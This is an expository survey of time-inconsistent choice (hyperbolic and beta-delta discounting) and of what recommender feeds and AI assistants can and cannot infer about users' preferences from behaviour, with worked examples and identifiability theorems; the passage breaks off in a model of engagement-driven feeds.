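# Inferring what people want from what they do when their choices are time-inconsistent: recommender systems and automated assistants

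## Time-inconsistent choices and how machines read preferences from behaviour

Recommender systems (the software that picks the posts and videos in a feed) and AI assistants learn what people want largely from their behaviour, such as what they click, how long they watch, and which of two answers they rate higher. But people often plan one thing and do another when the moment comes. Economists call it time inconsistency when a person ranks the same options differently only because one of them has come nearer in time. A system that learns from behaviour in the moment can mistake an impulse for a goal.

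Suppose someone decides at breakfast to be asleep by eleven, but opens a video app at ten to eleven and is still watching at half past twelve. At breakfast they preferred sleep to the videos, and they will again the next morning. The app has recorded a hundred minutes of viewing but not the breakfast decision, so software that ranks videos by expected viewing time will put similar videos at the top of the feed the following night.

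Engineers can observe people's choices but not their preferences. To work backwards from choices to preferences, they need a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how preferences produce actions. If the rule is wrong, the inferred preferences can be wrong however much data there is. The simplest rule is revealed preference, the assumption that people prefer what they choose. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that nearly all the user models that platforms build rely on this assumption, and that it would mislead even a platform that only wanted its users to be happy.

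### Discounting and preference reversals

The formal account of time inconsistency starts from discounting, the practice of giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Three formulas recur in this literature:

- **Exponential discounting** gives a reward at delay t the weight γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the weights run 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729.
- **Hyperbolic discounting** gives it the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4.
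- **Quasi-hyperbolic (beta-delta) discounting** gives a reward now the weight 1 and a reward at any later delay t the weight βδᵗ, with β below 1. The weights run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give a compact example of what the hyperbolic formula does. Let the weight at a delay of d days be 1/(1 + d), and offer a person 100 dollars now or 110 dollars tomorrow. The 100 dollars count in full, the 110 count half, so the comparison is 100 against 55 and the person takes the money now. Then move both payments a month away. A hundred dollars on day 30 is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and 110 dollars on day 31 is worth 110/32, or about 3.44. Now the person prefers to wait. When day 30 arrives the comparison is 100 against 55 again, and the person who had planned to wait takes the 100. (With these numbers the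 ranking flips when the smaller payment is nine days off.)

An exponential discounter can't switch like this. They compare 100 with 110γ today, and 100γ³⁰ with 110γ³¹ for the distant pair. The second comparison is the first with both sides multiplied by γ³⁰, so the answer is the same. Depending on how patient they are, they either take the 100 both times or wait both times.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz proved that exponential discounting is the only form that keeps preferences consistent over time. He imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, chooses the plan that is best as seen today, and can reconsider it later. In the best plan, the rate at which the discount weight falls determines how consumption should change from one date to the next. When the person reconsiders, every remaining date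 is closer, so each now has the weight that formerly belonged to a shorter delay. The old plan is still the best one only if the weight falls at the same proportional rate at every delay, which means the discount function must be a constant raised to the power of the delay t. Strotz called this the "harmony case".

One can check this by dividing each weight by the one before it. For exponential discounting, the ratio is always γ. For hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the ratios are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, rising towards 1. A day's wait therefore halves the value if it starts now, but reduces it by about 3 percent if it starts in a month.

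The beta-delta formula puts all of the inconsistency into the step between the present and the next period. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took it from an earlier model of altruism between generations and applied it to conflict within one person, because it resembles the hyperbola and is much easier to calculate with. When two neighbouring periods are both in the future, the second has δ times the weight of the first. Once the first becomes the present, the second has only βδ times its weight. Laibson plots the curve for β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. With these values, one period of delay removes about 41 percent of a reward's weight, and each further period removes only 1 percent of what remains. A person with those weights would plan to wait for the 110 dollars on every day before the thirtieth, then take the 100 when that day came.

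In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) gave the name "present bias" to the underlying tendency to put extra weight on costs and benefits that arrive now, compared with all later ones. Their example is a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Asked in February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that on the morning of 1 April most people would put the work off. They are appealing to the reader's own experience, and experiments are needed to find out how many people actually behave this way.

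### The gym membership

Whether people foresee their own reversals starts to matter when there are three steps instead of two. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. At either decision, the person can go home instead, for a reward of 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

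| Plan | Value before buying | Value once the membership is bought |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise and enjoy the benefit | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |
| Go home after buying | −1 | 0 |
| Go home without buying | 0 | (no longer available) |

At first, the person prefers the full plan to the alternatives. After the purchase, the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit still counts only half, so the person now prefers to go home despite having learned nothing new about gyms.

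A naive agent does not foresee its own changes of preference, so it buys the membership believing it will exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees the change, works out that buying would end in going home at a total value of −1, and so never buys. Skalse and Abate also define a "resolute" agent, which sticks to its initial ranking, so it buys and exercises. All three have the same rewards and the same discount function. Under exponential discounting the three definitions coincide, which is why there is no need to distinguish between them in ordinary models.

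A sophisticated agent may also be able to use a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts their own later choices. Suppose the gym also offers a contract that fines the member 2 for skipping. After the purchase, going home is worth −2 and exercising −1, so the person exercises and never pays the fine. The plan therefore keeps its initial value of 1, and the sophisticated person signs the contract.

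Strotz saw people restricting their own future choices in everyday life. He mentioned Christmas clubs, savings schemes that tied up money until December at poor rates of return, and said he took his own nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments even though this meant forgoing interest. Laibson adds pensions, houses and anything else that is costly to turn into cash, and calculates that over two-thirds of the 28.5 trillion dollars in domestic assets held by American households at the end of 1994 was illiquid. That figure is weaker evidence of a demand for commitment than it looks, since people also buy houses to live in, and Laibson grants that illiquid assets can have other attractions, such as high returns. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that only someone who expects to be tempted would pay to have fewer options, so demand for commitment is evidence of sophistication. They think most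 people are partly sophisticated and partly naive. The same person may book a stay at a weight-loss clinic and still wrongly believe that they will manage without cigarettes tomorrow.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a sophisticated person can do worse than a naive one when the reward is immediate and waiting would improve it. The sophisticated person knows they will give in near the end, so waiting until then is pointless and giving in slightly earlier becomes attractive. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier point, back towards the start. The naive person keeps waiting because they overestimate their future restraint. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021), a survey of the mathematical work that followed from Strotz, concludes that there may be no meaningful way to rank the types, because there is no common standard for comparing them.

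Naive and sophisticated people pose different problems for a system that infers preferences from behaviour. The naive gym member pays and never goes, while the sophisticated person who doesn't join looks just like someone with no interest in fitness. Similarly, a late-night viewer who foresees the trouble may delete the app, leaving a log that resembles that of a user who got bored.

### How feeds, assistants and algorithms read behaviour

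Feeds turn behaviour into predicted preference by way of engagement, meaning behaviour a platform can record, such as clicks, likes, watch time and session length. The social network X published its ranking code in January 2026, which makes it a convenient example. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the engineers removed every hand-written feature and left the work to a neural network that takes in each user's history of likes, replies, shares and other interactions. The developers' own description, xAI's *X algorithm*, sets out the next step. For each candidate post the network predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions, roughly:

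score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

This sum has no term for whether the user will be glad to have seen the post. Only the weights can reflect that, and each weight applies to a type of action regardless of the motive behind it. X's owner, Elon Musk, described one result in September 2024, in remarks quoted by the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP. He said that forwarding a post counts as one of the strongest signs of liking it, because forwarding takes effort, and that the system could not detect when a user had forwarded something out of outrage. Platforms rely on such signals because engagement is easy to measure, according to the researcher Ziv Epstein in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

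Assistants learn from people's judgements of their answers. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers typically show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people picked, and then adjust the assistant to produce answers that score well. Many developers also collect ratings from users during ordinary conversations. A rating is more deliberate than a click, but users usually give it within seconds or minutes of reading, before the advice has had any consequences. A student who wants to learn algebra, but at midnight wants the homework finished, may well rate the full solution above a hint.

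The general theory behind both practices is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward function an agent pursues from its observed actions. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with rewards and looks for good behaviour. IRL assumes a model of how the agent behaves and searches for rewards that would have produced the observed actions. People make mistakes, so the model must allow for error. It usually does this with softmax (or Boltzmann) choice, under which people choose better options more often and one parameter sets the size of their random errors. In the notation of Evans and colleagues, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows they pick the best option more reliably. Reward models for assistants commonly use the two-option version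 of this rule, in which the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores.

### Why a bias is not noise

Under softmax, every departure from the best choice is a random error, equally likely in any two situations with the same stakes. Evans and colleagues point out that human departures are more systematic. For example, someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit.

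Suppose the person smokes on nine occasions out of ten. Under softmax, the odds of smoking equal exp(α × (U_smoke − U_abstain)), so the exponent must be the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Smoking must therefore have the higher utility for any positive α. Random error can lower the frequency of the better option towards one half but not below it, so in a choice between two things, an algorithm using softmax always infers that the more frequent choice is the preferred one. More data makes this worse in a sense, because the algorithm becomes more certain of the same answer.

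Now suppose the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, and a cigarette brings a pleasure of 10 now and a harm of 15 tomorrow. At the moment of choice, the cigarette is worth 10 − 15/2 = 2.5, so the person smokes. A week ahead, the same cigarette is worth 10/8 − 15/9, or about −0.4, so the person would rather not smoke it. This person smokes most days but prefers abstaining on every day from the day after tomorrow onwards, and is indifferent about tomorrow's cigarette because its discounted pleasure and harm are equal. Evans and colleagues note that a model can predict such a person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values.

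An algorithm that assumes exponential discounting makes a similar mistake in the gym case, where someone buys a membership and then goes home without exercising. With the rewards above, no value of γ makes this sensible, because going home without buying is always better than buying and going home. An exponential discounter with γ above about 0.59 buys and exercises, and one with a lower γ never buys. The algorithm therefore has to treat the purchase or the skipped session as random, or else change the rewards, for instance by inferring that the person enjoys owning a membership card.

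An algorithm that assumes a strong present bias could make the opposite mistake. Plenty of people like smoking or watching late-night videos, and the algorithm could misread their contented habits as weakness. A count of their choices can't distinguish them from people who wish they could stop. Other behaviour sometimes helps, since a contented smoker has little reason to throw out a full packet. But Skalse and Abate prove that for agents who discount non-exponentially, even unlimited observation generally leaves the rewards too uncertain to recover the right long-run policy.

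### Changed tastes, false beliefs and habits

Several other things make people act against what they earlier said or did, and they call for different remedies.

A change in tastes is different from time-inconsistency. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes a person who reads everything about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring and the person loses interest, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness. Newer data would fix that feed, but for the late-night viewer it would only contain more late nights. In Strotz's account, people abandon yesterday's plan without any unexpected change of taste or new knowledge. He also distinguished the weight people give to a particular date from the weight they give to how near it is. Someone who wants champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday gives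 that date special weight, but there is no inconsistency if the weight doesn't grow as the date approaches.

False beliefs can produce a choice that looks like a preference. Evans and colleagues give the example of a diner who walks towards a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. The diner would change route if told, whereas the gym member already knows everything relevant.

Habit formation means that past consumption changes how much a person enjoys consuming now, as when each episode of a series makes the next more appealing. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that their framework allows for this. A person who foresees the effect and discounts exponentially can form habits and still be time-consistent.

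In practice a platform often can't tell a change of mind from a lapse. In October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see, and it combines those instructions with its existing signals. Trattner asks what should happen when an instruction conflicts with later behaviour. If a user asks on Sunday for fewer celebrity clips and watches a dozen on Tuesday night, they may have changed their mind or lapsed, and a response that suits one case would be wrong for the other.

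### Which preference, and whose

The Sunday request is a stated preference, what a person says they want when asked. A revealed-preference analysis would go by the Tuesday viewing. Neither is quite the same as a reflective preference, which is what a person would choose on consideration or at a distance from temptation. The 100-dollar example shows why it is risky to treat stated and reflective preferences as the same thing, as people sometimes do. When asked a month ahead, the person says they prefer the 110 dollars, but when asked on day 30, they say they prefer the 100. Similarly, a person's answer to a survey question in the middle of a viewing session may be as present-biased as any click.

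Economists disagree about whether the reflective preference deserves priority. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour what they call the long-run perspective, which judges outcomes by how a person, if fully informed, would now want to behave in the future. Strotz was more doubtful, because he thought of a person over time as a succession of different individuals. He concluded that "consumer sovereignty", the principle that people's own choices should decide, has no clear meaning when those individuals disagree. But he was still willing to trust people's decisions about periods that begin a couple of years off.

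Models of online platforms usually represent the conflict by treating the user as two decision-makers. Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive one System 1 and the forward-looking one System 2. They take the names from psychology but say that their model does not depend on the psychological theory. They also treat System 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences, so a guest who empties a bowl of crisps may not want the host to refill it. This is a stipulation about which system's interests count, and no behavioural data could establish it.

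How to interpret a user's behaviour also depends on which decisions a model assigns to each system. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, System 2 decides whether to visit the platform, but once the user is there, any item that appeals to System 1 leads them straight on to the next. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) assumes that System 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation and System 1 decides for how long. Under that assumption, starting a video is evidence about the user's goals, but spending forty minutes on it is not. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, System 1 may also have caused the user to start the video.

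## Proofs of what behaviour alone can and cannot reveal

So whether forty minutes of viewing is evidence about a user's goals depends on the model one starts from. Viewing data can show which model is right only if the model is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of that kind would single out one answer. Economists and computer scientists have proved several theorems about identifiability. Most of them assume that the observer knows more than any platform does, such as the exact probability of every action in every situation. If even that observer can't tell two people with different preferences apart, a platform with a finite and noisy log of the same behaviour can't either.

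### Tasks with a deadline

Someone may file a tax return on the last possible night because present bias makes people put off unpleasant tasks. A perfectly consistent person may also wait, because today is busy and tomorrow might not be. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, asked whether an observer could distinguish these explanations from finishing times alone.

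In their model, a person has T days in which to do a task once. Each day the person learns the payoff y from doing the task that day, which may be negative, and then either does it or waits. Each day's payoff is an independent draw from the same probability distribution. Either missing the deadline brings a penalty, or the task is mandatory and a person who hasn't done it before the last day must do it then, whatever the payoff. The person knows the distribution and discounts by the beta-delta formula. The observer doesn't know the distribution, but knows the exact probability that the person does the task on each day, given that they haven't done it earlier.

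The person does the task on day t if y is larger than the value of waiting, v(t). For a sophisticated person, Heidhues and Strack derive the rule

v(t) = βδ × E[y if y > v(t+1), otherwise 0] + δ × P(y ≤ v(t+1)) × v(t+1)

The first term covers the case where the person does the task tomorrow, which is one step away and so has weight βδ. The second covers the case where they wait again tomorrow. It has no additional β because v(t+1) already includes one.

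A two-day example is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a person must complete a costly task by the end of day two, and δ is 1. If they wait, they have no choice on day two, so on day one they compare that day's cost with β times the average cost.

| | Consistent person | Present-biased person |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cost on any given day | Anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.2 or 1, equally likely |
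| Average cost | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Does the task on day one if the cost is below | 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| Chance of finishing on day one | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An observer who watches each of them face many such tasks will see both finish half the tasks on day one. Whether the present-biased person is naive or sophisticated makes no difference here, because they have no choice on day two and so nothing to mispredict.

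The observer could estimate β by assuming a distribution of costs. If costs are assumed to be uniform between 0 and 1, someone with present-bias factor β finishes on day one with probability β/2, so the observer would infer from a rate of one half that β is 1. That estimate is right for the first person and wrong for the second. Even knowing the true distribution might not identify β. If the cost is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, anyone whose β is above one third does the task on day one when the cost is 0.2 and puts it off when the cost is 1, so all of these people finish on day one half the time.

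Heidhues and Strack prove that the difficulty is general. They consider any series of completion probabilities, strictly between 0 and 1, that never falls as the deadline approaches. For any β and δ up to 1, and any penalty, some distribution of y would lead a sophisticated person with those parameters to produce exactly that series. Their proof constructs the distribution by placing possible values of y exactly at the values of waiting and choosing their probabilities to match the observed rises in the completion rate. This turns the rule above into linear equations that can be solved in order. They prove the same for fully naive people, provided δ is below 1 and there is a real penalty for missing the deadline. They expect the result to hold for partly naive people too, but have not proved it.

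The requirement that the probabilities never fall excludes very little. Heidhues and Strack also prove that every beta-delta discounter in this setting becomes more likely to finish as the deadline nears, since there are fewer good days left to wait for. An observer who saw one person's completion rate fall could therefore reject the whole model, but a rising rate fits any degree of present bias, including none.

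In practice, economists often assume a particular shape for the distribution. To test the effect of assuming the wrong shape, Heidhues and Strack took a time-consistent person with five days to complete a mandatory task and y uniform between −1 and 1. The completion probabilities are then about 0.26, 0.30, 0.38, 0.50 and 1. They supposed that an analyst knew these probabilities exactly, knew the true mean and standard deviation of y, and knew that δ is 1, but fitted other standard distributions. A normal distribution gave a β of about 0.82, a logistic one about 0.76 and an extreme-value one about 0.57. The true β was 1, but the estimates across all the variants ranged from 0.561 to 0.819. The analyst could not have detected the mistake from the fit, because the normal distribution reproduced the probabilities closely. An analyst who chose the best-fitting variant would have reported a naive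 person with a β of about 0.82.

Similarly, a pile-up of last-minute finishes need not be a sign of procrastination. Heidhues and Strack describe a fine due within ten days, with a further 5 dollars to pay if it is late. They compare a consistent person with a sophisticated one whose β is 0.7, each with a suitable log-normal distribution of costs. The two people's payment probabilities differ by less than 1 percent on every day, and both have a slightly better than even chance of paying on the last day.

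Asking people what waiting is worth to them helps more. In the tax example, one could ask each day how much the person would pay for someone else to file the return immediately, with no hassle. A consistent person delays only in the hope of a better day. That hope is worth much only if the effort of filing varies a lot from day to day, in which case the value of waiting drops quickly as the deadline approaches. A present-biased person's value of waiting drops more slowly.

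A few such answers are not enough. In the two-day example, the present-biased person finishes on day one half the time and would pay 0.42 that evening to be rid of the task. The same is true of a consistent person whose costs are uniform between 0 and 0.84. In the five-day example, with δ known to be 1, Heidhues and Strack find that any β between 0.82 and 1.28 fits both the completion rates and the valuations. With 20 days of data the range becomes very narrow, but if δ is unknown, they still can't reject a β of 0.84. These results assume a sophisticated person who values money linearly, and an observer who learns each valuation exactly.

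Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider note in later work that the theorem applies to a fixed environment with a single deadline, and Heidhues and Strack warn against extending it to every kind of data. But it does apply to an assistant that only records when its user ticks off each task. A user who keeps finishing at the last minute may need earlier reminders, or may be sensibly waiting for a quiet afternoon.

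### Inferring rewards when the discounting is known

Suppose instead that the observer knew exactly how a person discounts and whether the person foresees their own reversals, so that only the rewards were unknown. Skalse and Abate show that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is meant to recover those rewards, would still fall far short of doing so.

A behavioural model here is a function f that turns a reward function R into a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The model f determines R up to a set T of transformations if f(R₁) = f(R₂) exactly when some transformation in T turns R₁ into R₂. If T contained only multiplication by positive numbers, for instance, behaviour would determine everything about the rewards except their units. An observer can learn less about R when T is larger.

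The behaviour of an exponential discounter who chooses by softmax determines their rewards only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. This holds even if the observer knows the discount factor and the environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the result, which it credits to Magnac and Thesmar's work of 2002. Softmax depends only on differences between the values of the available actions, so adding the same amount to all of them does not change the choice probabilities. The ambiguity does little harm as long as whoever uses the inferred rewards discounts as the person does, because the same actions are then best under all the candidate rewards.

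Skalse and Abate extend the softmax model to people who discount in other ways, with separate versions for the resolute, naive and sophisticated agents of the gym example. A resolute agent values every reward by its delay from the starting date, so its first self decides for all the later ones. Naive and sophisticated agents measure delay from the current step, and differ only in that the sophisticated agent correctly predicts what its later selves will do.

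The resolute version is unusual because the person may act differently in the same situation depending on when they reach it. For example, a person with hyperbolic discounting and k = 1 might choose between a reward of 2 now and 3 one step later. If they face this choice at the start, they compare 2 with 1.5 and take the 2. If they reach it after two steps, they compare 2/3 with 3/4 and wait for the 3. The sophisticated version needs a rule for ties, since a later self may be indifferent between two actions when an earlier self is not. Skalse and Abate assume that tied actions are equally likely.

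For naive and sophisticated people, behaviour provably determines the rewards up to modified forms of the same potential. The proofs give no exact result for resolute people, whose valuations depend on the date although their rewards do not.

The ambiguity becomes harmful when the planner discounts differently from the person, as an assistant meant to serve the person's long-run goals would. The gym example shows how. Following the construction in Skalse and Abate's proof, we add 20 to the reward for joining and subtract 40 from the rewards for exercising and skipping, the two options that follow joining.

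| | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Skipping after joining | 0 | −40 |
| Later benefit of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Value of joining and exercising, as the person sees it on the first day | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the same plan to an exponential planner with γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −7.1 |

On the day of joining, the loss of 40 is one step away and counts as 20, so it cancels the gain. After joining, both options are worse by the same amount, so the choice between them does not change. Whether naive or sophisticated, the person would therefore behave the same under both sets of rewards. An assistant that planned for them with γ = 0.9 would recommend joining and exercising under the first set and staying at home under the second. It could not learn which set was right from these choices, however many times it observed them.

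Skalse and Abate prove that every reward function has a misleading alternative of this kind in almost any episodic environment, unless the planner gives the next step the same weight as the person does. For example, with γ = 0.5, the alteration above would cancel for the assistant as well. A second theorem covers planners whose weights differ from the person's only after the next step, but it guarantees a misleading alternative only in some environments.

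Skalse and Abate need the environment to be episodic, meaning that it must end within a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, a stream of rewards could have infinite value, because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity. A feed that someone may use for years fits this assumption only if one divides that use into periods of limited length. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, and an observer who already knows the person's discount function.

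These results also describe the worst case. They show that a misleading twin exists, but not that an algorithm will choose it. Few people would believe the altered column, in which missing one session is worse than the exercise was in the original. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of background knowledge for rewards that vary over time, for example by assuming that they switch rarely or depend on a shared set of features. Such assumptions can rule out many candidates, but they have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

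### When the way people plan is also unknown

Both results so far assume that the observer knows the general form of the person's bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

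Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up. Every reward function is still possible. For any R at all, one can define a planner that produces the observed policy when given R, and they call the proof trivial. Applied to the person who means to sleep at eleven and watches videos until half past twelve, the pairs that fit include these:

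- The viewer wants both sleep and entertainment, and plans with a present bias.
- The viewer wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the rewards are.
- The viewer gets a reward of 1 for each thing they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the largest immediate reward.
- The viewer gets −1 for each thing they do, and the planner always takes the smallest immediate reward.

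Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate. The third is more or less revealed preference taken literally, in which the viewer wanted every minute they watched. A fifth pair reverses the sign of every reward in the first and has a planner that reverses them back. In that pair, the viewer dislikes both sleep and entertainment and is systematically bad at avoiding them.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But one can write each degenerate pair by adding a few lines of code to the policy, so all three are close to the minimum length. The reversed pair needs only two more minus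 signs than the original, so simplicity can't even distinguish a set of goals from its opposite.

The sensible pair is probably more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to include many details like that. It would also depend on judgements about what is rational, which differ between cultures and even within one person from one occasion to the next. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part but don't prove it, and they label its conclusion a conjecture. The rest depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible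 pair had a one-character name.

Choosing the wrong pair can lead to a large loss. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the greatest possible loss. The helper can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

Yet people infer one another's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people did not learn these assumptions from observation, and they hope that a small set of them would be enough to infer the rest from data. One proposed assumption is that the planner and the reward function are about equally complex, which would exclude the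 three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is not enough, because one could still use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

They also consider data about how a person reaches a decision. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she calls because she works out from the cards that she will probably win, she wants the money. If she calls because she works out from his manner that she will probably lose, she wants to flatter him. One can tell her motive from her reasoning, although the action is the same in both cases. One could find such reasoning in a computer program by reading its code, provided the variables mean what their names suggest, but to find it in a person,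 one would first have to know what the activity in the brain represents.

The theorem gives reason to doubt proposals to have an algorithm learn people's biases and goals together from behaviour, with simplicity as the only assumption. It does not rule out methods that make a specific assumption, such as that a person is present-biased, although the degenerate pairs would fit that person's behaviour just as well.

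### Facts that change the future but not the present

Economists who estimate discounting from everyday choices also have to add an assumption, and they usually choose a narrow one. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study sophisticated beta-delta discounters who repeatedly choose from a few options, where each choice affects the situation they will face next. They first confirm that choices alone cannot determine β and δ, because once one option's utility is set to zero as a reference point, exactly one set of utilities fits the data perfectly for any β and δ.

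They then add exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that some fact alters a person's future prospects without altering how much they would enjoy a given option now. In their margarine example, the price of a rival brand has no effect on how much a shopper likes the brand in hand. But today's prices help to predict next week's, and buying a brand today may make the shopper loyal to it later. If rival prices affect whether the shopper buys this brand or a different kind of spread, the shopper must be looking ahead, and the size of the effect depends on how much weight they give the future. A video app might use early meetings in the same way, by assuming that a meeting tomorrow makes the consequences of staying up worse without making tonight's videos less enjoyable. That assumption would be wrong for a user who worries about meetings.

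At least two restrictions are necessary, because there are two unknowns, β and δ. In a three-period example, a restriction in the second period reveals the product βδ, the weight the person gives to the next period. A restriction in the first period then lets us separate β from δ, because the third period is two steps away from the first. In longer problems the equations may have several solutions, but Abbring and colleagues prove that the number is finite except in special cases.

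Identifiability assumes unlimited data, however, and the estimates are poor with a large but finite amount. Abbring and colleagues simulated 100 data sets, each containing the choices of a million people over three periods, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Their method recovered both numbers from the exact choice probabilities, but its estimates from the simulated choices were spread along the curve β × δ = 0.4. The product was therefore fairly precise, but the separate values were not. This happens because β and δ nearly always appear multiplied together in the equations, and only one term, which contains βδ², distinguishes them.

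An ordinary exponential model fitted to data from the same process gave a discount factor of 0.40, which made the present-biased people look consistent but very impatient. An assistant should treat these two groups differently, because only the present-biased people would later depart from their own plans and might want help keeping to them.

The evidence for this imprecision is a simulation with one set of parameters and the algebra that explains it. Abbring and colleagues also applied the method to households' margarine purchases, but left those results out of the version posted in 2025 because the remaining authors could no longer access the proprietary data. They conclude that exclusion restrictions capture preference reversals, the defining feature of present bias, only indirectly.

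### Extra data that would help

The remedies differ from one result to the next:

- For tasks with a deadline, Heidhues and Strack suggest asking people on many different days what they would pay to keep waiting or to extend the deadline. Contracts that pay out according to a person's own later behaviour could show whether the person predicts it correctly. Paying to make one's own payoffs worse would be evidence that a person expects problems of self-control, just as demand for commitment is.
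- For rewards under known discounting, Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL alone can be insufficient, and they don't propose a particular remedy. They do cite work that narrows the candidates by combining behaviour from several environments, though for exponential discounters. Varying the delay would help in the gym example. With an extra day between joining and the first session, a sophisticated person with the altered rewards would join, and one with the original rewards still would not.
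- For unknown planners, Armstrong and Mindermann show that more behaviour does not help by itself. They suggest starting from people's judgements of when others are being irrational, which often agree, or from knowledge of how the person reaches decisions.
- For separating β from δ, Abbring and colleagues need choices from at least three periods and facts that affect only the future. They think it more promising to look for preference reversals directly, or for people's willingness to restrict their own later choices. Even a reversal is evidence of present bias only if the person's tastes stay the same, since someone who would wait a day for a second apple next year, but not today, might simply expect to like apples more by then.

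## Mathematical models of feeds that learn from engagement

Unlike the observers in those proofs, which only watch, a feed acts on what it has learned. It picks the next video, records the response and adjusts its picks, so a wrong inference about the user changes the behaviour it learns from afterwards. Several researchers have built small mathematical models of this loop. In a model, they can specify what a session is worth to the user, which a platform never observes, and calculate how that value changes when the platform tries to make sessions longer.

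### Chips and salad

Kleinberg and colleagues begin with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, and the guest empties it again and goes home feeling that they ate too many. The guest would have welcomed the refill if the bowl had held salad, but the host sees an empty bowl in both cases.

A sensible host would not ban crisps and would keep refilling the salad, but it is hard to know which food is which. Online content includes both kinds. In a poster about the work, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the most-viewed calculus tutorial might simply be the best one, while clickbait can get many views and have little value. Platforms also know less about their content than restaurants know about their food, and they choose from a far larger supply.

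The model's platform is altruistic but can observe only how long users stay, so any harm it does comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from a wish to sell advertising.

### The two phases of a session

A user goes through a feed one item at a time. Four numbers describe the situation:

- The value v is the average benefit that the forward-looking System 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
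- The outside option W is what System 2 would get by spending the same time elsewhere.
- The span q is the probability, after each item, that System 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- The moreishness p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive System 1, in which case the user moves straight on to the next.

If an item doesn't appeal to System 1, System 2 decides whether the user stays. System 2 is sophisticated, so when it decides whether to open the app, it accounts for the items that System 1 will make the user consume.

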